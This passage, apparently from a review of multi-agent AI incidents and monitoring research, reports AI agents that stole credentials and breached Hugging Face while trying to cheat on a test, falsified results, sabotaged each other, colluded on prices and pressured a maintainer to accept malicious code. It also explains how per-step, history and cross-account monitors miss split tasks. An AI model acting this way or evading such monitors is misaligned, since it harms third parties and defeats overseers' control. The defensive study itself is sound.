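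Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on July 16. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. OpenAI linked the breach to its model on July 20, after an alert about agents' activity on its own systems led it to credentials stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI had held records of the agents' messages and reasoning throughout, which would have been enough for stateful monitoring if anyone had been examining them together.

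### Splitting and spreading on the message board

The agents divided the work. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received work originating with this coordinator. Other coordinators took over for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

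Dividing the work let these agents pursue several approaches at once. Unlike the hackers' subagents in 2025, they could see what the work was for. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical.

Agents also shared useful discoveries with each other. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Another agent posted a reproduction of the method, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. OpenAI also describes an agent built on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that took a credential from the board and used it to read protected data.

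It is harder to tell whether the willingness to misbehave also spread. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", which is the kind of reasoning the domino effect would produce. Of 533 agents that had joined the board at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. But these agents weren't a random sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

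METR also had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and an attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring system or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
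| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected to learn something useful for cheating on the test, while only about a fifth mentioned helping others. This suggests that the board mainly gave agents new ways to pursue a goal they already had. It doesn't rule out imitation, because an agent can be influenced by others without saying so in its reasoning. METR also didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

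Agents could also influence each other toward restraint. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

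Much of the work continued because the agents were mistaken about how they would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks without solving them, but they didn't submit these answers, believing that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the answers would have passed. The mistaken belief was partly an error cascade, because one agent passed it to the main coordinator in a message, and partly a shared misreading, because agents also got it from a paper about the test. Other mistakes didn't last. When an agent wrongly predicted when the agents' environments would next restart, others soon noticed that the restart hadn't happened. As in the models of how errors spread, a mistake was easier to correct when agents had evidence of their own.

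METR's evidence has weaknesses. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they examined and could remove nonpublic information from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Agents had deliberately falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

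### Whether cooperation adds ability

METR thinks the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have achieved alone. For example, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances at the test so that others could learn from the results. But METR notes that the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring system, and that some of their coordination may have been a distraction. Isolated agents had also shown similar tendencies. In early May, before there was a message board, an agent working on an ordinary spreadsheet task tried to break through the server to reach the internet.

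*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* more directly compares agents working together with agents working independently. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Anthropic also had independent agents search assigned parts of the projects' core code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview.

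| Measure | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but they used four times as many tokens. They found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, three times the independent agents' total. Roughly half of their flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't supposed to look. Without those, the coordinated agents would have found about 32, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure, and the independent agents found so few flaws that chance could account for much of the remaining gap.

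The comparison is therefore little evidence that communicating helped the agents find more flaws for the same number of tokens. Much of the coordinated agents' advantage came from choosing where to look, which independent agents could also do. Running 45 agents with that freedom but no forum would separate the two effects. The groups found only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods would find more than using either one. Anthropic also saw the coordinated agents build tools and specialize, and expects such cooperation to outperform independent work in future.

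Anderson argues that coordination matters more in a real attack, because many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from controlling one small part of the company's systems to having high-level access to several in under 13 hours. But running many agents at once would account for part of that speed, even if they never communicated.

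Dividing information among agents can also make them worse at a task. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts given to all four agents favored the wrong option, and the facts that would have corrected the choice were split among individual agents. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

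### Conflict without an attacker

Anthropic based another experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With all the models it tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was never settled.

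All three instructions were harmless, and no agent passed on a mistake or a malicious request. Comparing the instructions before the agents started could have revealed the conflict. Checking each instruction on its own at each step would have missed it, although it might have caught the sabotage later.

Agents can also cause trouble by behaving alike. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. In a pricing game, competing agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching public listings, so cutting off their messages didn't stop the collusion.

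### The cases nobody counts

Anderson describes another case of agents working together without permission, reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute in August 2026. During security tests, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. The model also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in the OpenAI case, and notes that these agents too may already have been inclined to misbehave.

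Companies' threat reports suggest that criminals and state-backed hackers now often use groups of agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDEZ, Anthropic said that AI enabled most of the operations "via direct execution or orchestration" and that they involved multi-agent frameworks. This doesn't show how many split a task to hide its purpose, because a group of agents might divide the work just to finish sooner.

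Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. This finding may help investigators decide where to look, but the sample includes only people who were caught. If monitoring detects large automated operations more easily than other misuse, the sample will overrepresent them. It may also miss people who split their work across several providers.

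The number of known cases can't show how common such misuse is. Ten detected operations would mean 20 in total if the provider catches half of them, and 1,000 if it catches 1%. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many harmless jobs people give to groups of agents.

Incident records also don't show what a single agent would have done in the same situation. Anthropic contrasts the 2025 campaign with earlier hacking in which people directed the AI more closely, but the attackers and methods also differed. A provider could learn more by replaying recorded tasks, giving one agent the whole request and others only their parts, with the same cover story each time. For the message board, researchers could repeat the test with and without a way for agents to communicate. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and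 restricted access after the attack.

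## Tests of safeguards that look beyond the single step

OpenAI held records that could have exposed its agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody examined them together. Researchers have tested automated checks that examine an orchestrator's whole plan, one user's history, or many separate sessions, often from different accounts. A whole-plan check can't help when a user submits a task already split into pieces, because no orchestrator has made a plan to check. Checks on a user's history or across sessions can still help if the provider keeps the requests and can tell which ones belong together.

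### Whole plans in a simulated company

Ahad and colleagues tested their verifier on 14 office requests like the one for the board's live figures, covering finance, security and personnel. A small open-weight model from OpenAI acted as the orchestrator and split each request into three subtasks. To measure how easily a plan gets past per-step checks, Ahad and colleagues define a fragmentation score:

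fragmentation score = 1 − the highest harm score that any check gives to any subtask

Harm scores run from 0 to 1. If a plan's three subtasks score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, its fragmentation score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A check that blocks any subtask scoring 0.5 or more would pass all three.

The experiment used two safety classifiers to score harm, and neither flagged any of the 42 subtasks. Yet 10 of the 14 plans (71%) counted as breaking company policy, and all 14 received a fragmentation score of 1.0.

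The paper's first theorem concerns checks that block a subtask when its harm score reaches a threshold τ. A plan passes all of them exactly when its fragmentation score is greater than 1 − τ. Because the fragmentation score is defined as 1 minus the highest subtask harm score, this condition just means that every subtask scores below τ, so the theorem restates the definition of passing. Ahad and colleagues conclude that no better per-step classifier could close the gap, but that doesn't follow, because a better classifier would give the same subtasks different scores. Spera's three-element proof is a sounder argument for the general point.

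The researchers' own data suggest that a better per-step check would have caught some of these plans. According to the abstract, every subtask passed six families of classifiers. The two classifiers that supplied the fragmentation scores look for dangerous or offensive text, which a breach of a company's data policy needn't contain. But a third classifier, which didn't count towards the scores, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, though it was a poor detector, since it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. When the researchers asked a language model to look for violations in single steps, it found them in all 14 plans.

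### A verifier that defined its own successes

The verifier is a language model that reads the whole plan and must name the policy clause that the plan breaks. Ahad and colleagues report that the verifier and a set of fixed rules together detected all ten confirmed cases. The verifier also flagged all ten by itself, because being flagged by the verifier was one of the five conditions a case had to meet to count as confirmed.

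All 14 plans met the other four conditions, so the attack's 71% success rate is the share of plans that the verifier flagged. A more sensitive verifier that flagged 12 plans would have raised the success rate to 86% and still had a perfect detection record, while one that flagged none would have lowered the success rate to zero.

The fixed rules provide better evidence, because they played no part in the definition. They track where data come from and where they go, and flag, for example, a plan that retrieves more records than it needs and sends them outside the company. They flagged 12 of the 14 plans and none of the harmless ones. But the same researchers wrote the rules and the harmless plans, so the rules may work less well on other people's plans.

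To test for false positives, Ahad and colleagues wrote ten harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones but stayed within policy, for example by asking for totals instead of individual records. The orchestrator failed to produce a plan for two of them, and the verifier flagged none of the other eight. Eight plans are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low, because a verifier that wrongly flagged 31% of harmless plans would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight.

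The verifier was also uncertain about some of the plans, despite its score of ten out of ten. Ahad and colleagues recommend automatically rejecting a plan when the verifier's estimated probability of a violation is above 0.85, and sending less certain cases to a person. Only four of the ten plans exceeded 0.85, and two were below 0.25. Under this rule, a human reviewer would have had to decide on the other six harmful plans.

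A whole-plan check needs the policy as well as the plan. When the researchers asked the orchestrator to assess its own plans without outside context, it flagged none of the 14. Another check tested whether each subtask served the user's stated goal, and every subtask passed, since a step can serve the goal and still break a rule. All the plans had three fixed steps and the agents were simulated, so the findings don't cover longer jobs in which an orchestrator revises its plan as results come in.

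Newer designs, such as *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), address some of these problems. In this system, an agent writes a structured plan, and software formally verifies it against written rules before the agent uses any tool. If the system blocks an action during the job, the verified plan gives the agent an approved way forward, without which it may be unable to finish the task. In tests on several benchmarks, *Soteria* violated none of the rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives. The guarantee covers only harms that the rules address.

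*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) proposes a design for household and industrial robots in which a separate agent, the judge, looks for hazards in combinations of individually acceptable steps. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids harm, but the judge sees only the plan, which would make it harder to persuade. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a sensible precaution, since one sentence about prior approval made a large difference to an agent's compliance.

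### One user's history

A test of user-level monitoring needs tasks that a provider would want to stop and that a user couldn't easily do without the provider's model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions that weak models get wrong, strong models with safety training refuse, and strong models that don't refuse can answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge, then filtered the results. About 1% passed, giving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

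The researchers treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it. One of the three, GPT-4.1, had also written the questions. No expert supplied the answers, and models can make the same mistake, so some of the answers may be wrong.

The benchmark measures misuse uplift, which is the share of questions a user's weak model gets right with a strong model's help minus the share it gets right alone. GPT-5 answered only 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions and used GPT-5's replies to the parts, it got 45% right. The same weak model got about 30% right when it split the questions and answered the parts itself, so GPT-5's help added roughly 15 points.

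The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues say this is partly because the models were more willing to answer such questions directly, so splitting them added less. With only 15 questions, each one also changes the score by almost 7 percentage points. The uplift depends even more on the user's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, scored 73% on the biology questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. As open-weight models improve, monitoring a provider's stronger model will prevent less of this kind of misuse.

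The researchers then tested whether a monitor could identify users who split harmful questions. They compared a check on single requests with a check that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

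| Judging model | Requests one at a time | User's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The history helped the larger model much more. It also helped most when few of a user's requests were harmful. When one request in 400 was harmful, 0.4% of the alarms from the check on single requests were correct at the setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases. For the check on the user's history, 18% of the alarms were correct.

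That is a large improvement, but 18% is still low. Across the test conditions, precision at that setting was between 13% and 19%, or about four to seven false alarms for every correct one. A column in the paper labeled the false positive rate is 1 minus the precision, so it doesn't show what share of harmless users the monitor would flag. Malicious users are probably rarer in a real service than in the test, which would lower the precision further, as in the example of one malicious user in 10,000. But the test's harmless users all asked about subjects close to the harmful ones, and most real users would be easier to tell apart from malicious ones.

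### Catching the harm in time

In 2026, Pramod and colleagues tested 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. Some of the transcripts contain malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email that the agent reads. Others contain split tasks from a collection by Chen and colleagues, whose sequential monitor judges after each message what the requests so far add up to. The best monitors in the 2026 test reached an AUC of 0.95 on the split tasks. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.86 for user histories, because these monitors could read the agent's replies and tool calls, and each harmful task was in a single transcript.

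A monitor can have a high AUC even if its alarms are badly timed, because an alarm counts at any point, even after the agent has sent the stolen data. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured whether the first alarm came within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a conversation in which nothing harmful had happened yet, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the harm. For split tasks, the window was typically 10 messages long, and all 17 monitors were poor at raising their first alarm inside it.

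Showing a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that tracked suspicion as it accumulated caught it. Pramod and colleagues also cite Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better when they see less.

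One model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages in the transcripts and simulated its tool results, so the monitors may have learned patterns specific to that model. Each transcript also covers only one conversation, so the tests leave out the harder problem of deciding which conversations to read together.

### Finding related questions in separate sessions

Liao and colleagues studied this harder problem. They also compared eight models, each of which answered 3,000 harmless-looking questions derived from 600 harmful goals (50 in each of 12 subject areas). Across the models, 90% of the answers contained no refusal, which shows why a monitor can't rely on the model's own refusals.

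Another 7% were partial refusals, which GPT-5.2 gave more often than any other model. It tended to object and then describe the legitimate version of the same work, which the model that combined the answers could use. A provider that counts every objection as a successful refusal would therefore overestimate its protection. A stateful monitor would do better to assess the information the answers revealed.

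The usefulness of the combined answers is less certain. Liao and colleagues had four judge models score each result separately. GPT-5.2's results averaged 0.98 out of 1, and the smallest model's averaged 0.85. The judges gave the maximum score to between 69% and 90% of the results, which makes strong models hard to tell apart. In the direct comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B, at least three of the four judges agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 goals, but all four agreed for only 123. The researchers also did not compare the combined answers with what the models would have provided if asked directly.

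The safeguard has two stages. A small retrieval model searches a bank of earlier questions for ones that serve the same goal as the new question, and a second model then judges the group. Ordinary search tools match wording or subjects, so they can miss questions that share only a goal. For example, someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

Liao and colleagues trained their retrieval model on sets of questions that came from the same task. The model has 22 million parameters, less than 4% as many as the larger search models they compared it with, but it found more of the related questions. On reworded questions, its top ten results included 65% of the questions from the same task, compared with 59% for the best larger model.

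In the main test, the judging model received each question along with the five that the retrieval model ranked highest. The test used 1,102 questions from harmful tasks and 903 from harmless ones.

| Judging model | Harmful questions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 843 (76%) | 81 (9.0%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 817 (74%) | 78 (8.6%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 793 (72%) | 130 (14.4%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 645 (59%) | 32 (3.5%) |

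The largest judging model was the least likely to raise an alarm, so it missed more harmful questions than the other judges but wrongly flagged the fewest honest users. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, 91% of the alarms were correct, but only because more than half of the questions were harmful. If one question in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

Better retrieval alone wouldn't raise the detection rate much. Liao and colleagues also gave the judging model five questions known to come from the same task. Llama 3.1 then caught 77.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 76.5% when the retrieval model chose the questions. Most of the remaining misses therefore came from the judging model's errors, though correct grouping did reduce false alarms.

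Another test hid the questions among 50,000 real ones from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The retrieval model's first choice came from the right task 96% of the time. Adding similar-looking questions from other tasks lowered this to 77%. When more competing tasks were added, the first choice was correct for 51% to 62% of harmful questions, depending on the retrieval model, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. This test measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the complete safeguard would raise among real conversations.

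### A live monitor across accounts

Searching a bank of old questions is only useful against an attack in progress if the search is fast. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that works while requests arrive, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with similar ones from any account. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse. The system seldom needed this last step, so it added very little delay for about 99% of the simulated traffic.

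The researchers mixed attacks on standard cybersecurity exercises with harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that used the same model but read each conversation separately. They counted a campaign, meaning all the conversations in one attack, as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
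|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, a monitor that read across accounts caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns than the ordinary monitor at the same false alarm rate. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 85% of campaigns and refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor interrupted 9.0% of them to catch as many. The gain is moderate, and Brown and colleagues report that it narrows when the harmless traffic becomes very large. A large provider probably receives a far smaller share of harmful conversations than this test included.

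One refusal doesn't necessarily stop a campaign, so how early a monitor catches it also matters. The researchers counted the harmful steps before a campaign was caught, or all of its steps if the monitor missed it. For 99% of campaigns, this count was at most about 25 at the more sensitive setting and at most about 37 with an ordinary monitor, which caught 68% of campaigns.

The researchers also had six people with full access to the monitor's workings attack it for two months, and they redesigned parts of it in response to the failures this exposed. This is a harder test than most safeguards receive, but it doesn't show how the final version would fare against new attackers. Brown and colleagues say a determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

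### Stored histories, honest users and unlinked accounts

Stateful monitoring requires a provider to store and search conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Liao and colleagues list privacy, consent, access and the length of storage as unsolved problems. They point out that some providers already store conversations so that a chatbot can remember its users. Storage is therefore feasible, but someone who lets a chatbot remember their preferences hasn't necessarily agreed to let a safety system compare their questions with a stranger's.

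Some safeguards need less user data than others. The check by Brown and colleagues on a user's history keeps at most 30 requests per person, but the requests that look most suspicious may also be among the most private, such as questions about drugs or illness. A check of the whole plan needs no user history, which is a good reason for a company that runs its own orchestrator to start with that check.

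Honest users can also suffer when a monitor combines their requests with unrelated ones and infers a harmful goal that nobody had. Liao and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to select cases for further examination, with limits that each provider must set. Sending an alarm to a reviewer instead of refusing the request spares the user an interruption, but a person then reads the conversation, and the review may finish too late to prevent the harm. The choice should probably depend on whether the action is reversible. Delaying an agent's publication of customer records does little harm compared with a disclosure that nobody can undo.

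Users with several accounts are a more basic problem. Brown and colleagues reply that opening new accounts takes effort, that payment and identity checks could make it harder, and that frequent switching may look unusual. They also note that Anthropic disrupted the 2025 spying campaign partly by banning accounts. But in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies for services that can't link requests to one person. None stopped the attacks while keeping refusals to at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of other traffic. The live monitor's results don't contradict this, because at every setting described above it refused something in more than 1% of harmless conversations, though the two studies counted refusals differently.

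Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs something beyond the text of the requests, such as reliable links between identities, a barrier to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks would make monitoring more accurate but would also end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it.

These remedies help little when the parts of a task go to different companies, as they did when Jones and colleagues paired models from different developers. Providers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did with industry partners after the 2025 campaign, but none of these experiments tested a monitor that covers more than one provider.
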